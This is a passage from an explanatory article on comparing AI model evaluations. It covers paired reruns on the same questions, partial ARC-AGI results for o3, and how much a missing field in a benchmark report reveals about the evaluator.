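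When neither approach is enough, someone with access can rerun part of the test on pinned snapshots. Epoch AI similarly ran only part of a test when the company hosting DeepSeek-V3.2 kept returning errors. It drew a random sample of 100 FrontierMath problems and retried each until it finished, accepting a larger standard error. If another company serves an open-weight model, Model Equality Testing can first check whether the endpoint matches the published weights. A bridging test can cover a mode that neither report tested.

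In a rerun, both models should get the same questions. Suppose one model solves 62 of 100 and the other solves 52. If the two had taken different random samples, the gap would be only 1.4 times its standard error. But if they took the same 100 questions, the evaluators can count the questions that only one model solved. If the first model alone solved 13 and the second alone solved 3, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time.

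Sometimes the right decision is not to rank the models. At high reasoning effort, o3 returned answers to only 37 of 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and 82% of those answers were correct. Its score on all 100 tasks could range from about 30%, if every missing task counted as a failure, to about 93%, if every one counted as a success. ARC Prize noticed that answers returned early were more likely to be correct, so 82% was probably too high for the full set. It published the partial results with a warning and kept them off its leaderboard.

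### Why a blank isn't a bad result

OpenAI's September post gave no score for Fable 5.1 on the Coding Agent Index. Artificial Analysis published the model's score that same day, and at 70 it was the highest on the index. A reader who saw only OpenAI's post might have guessed that Fable 5.1 had done badly or that nobody had tested it. OpenAI may have wanted to leave out a rival's better score, or it may have finished the table before the result came out, but a reader can't tell which from the blank alone.

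A blank field is stronger evidence that an evaluator is hiding something when honest evaluators rarely leave that field empty. Suppose a quarter of reports come from evaluators with an embarrassing result to hide, and 95% of those reports omit the test date. If 80% of the other reports also omit it, a missing date raises the probability that the evaluator is hiding something from 25% to only 28%. The 80% figure is close to current practice, since the audit found dates in fewer than one in five full texts. If only 10% of the other reports omitted the date, a missing one would raise the probability to 76%. Blank fields will therefore become more informative if more evaluators follow reporting standards.

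When a report omits a detail, readers can conclude less from its results. If a developer doesn't say whether safeguards were on during a hazard test, readers shouldn't assume the model is dangerous, but they also can't use a low score as evidence that the model would be safe without those safeguards.
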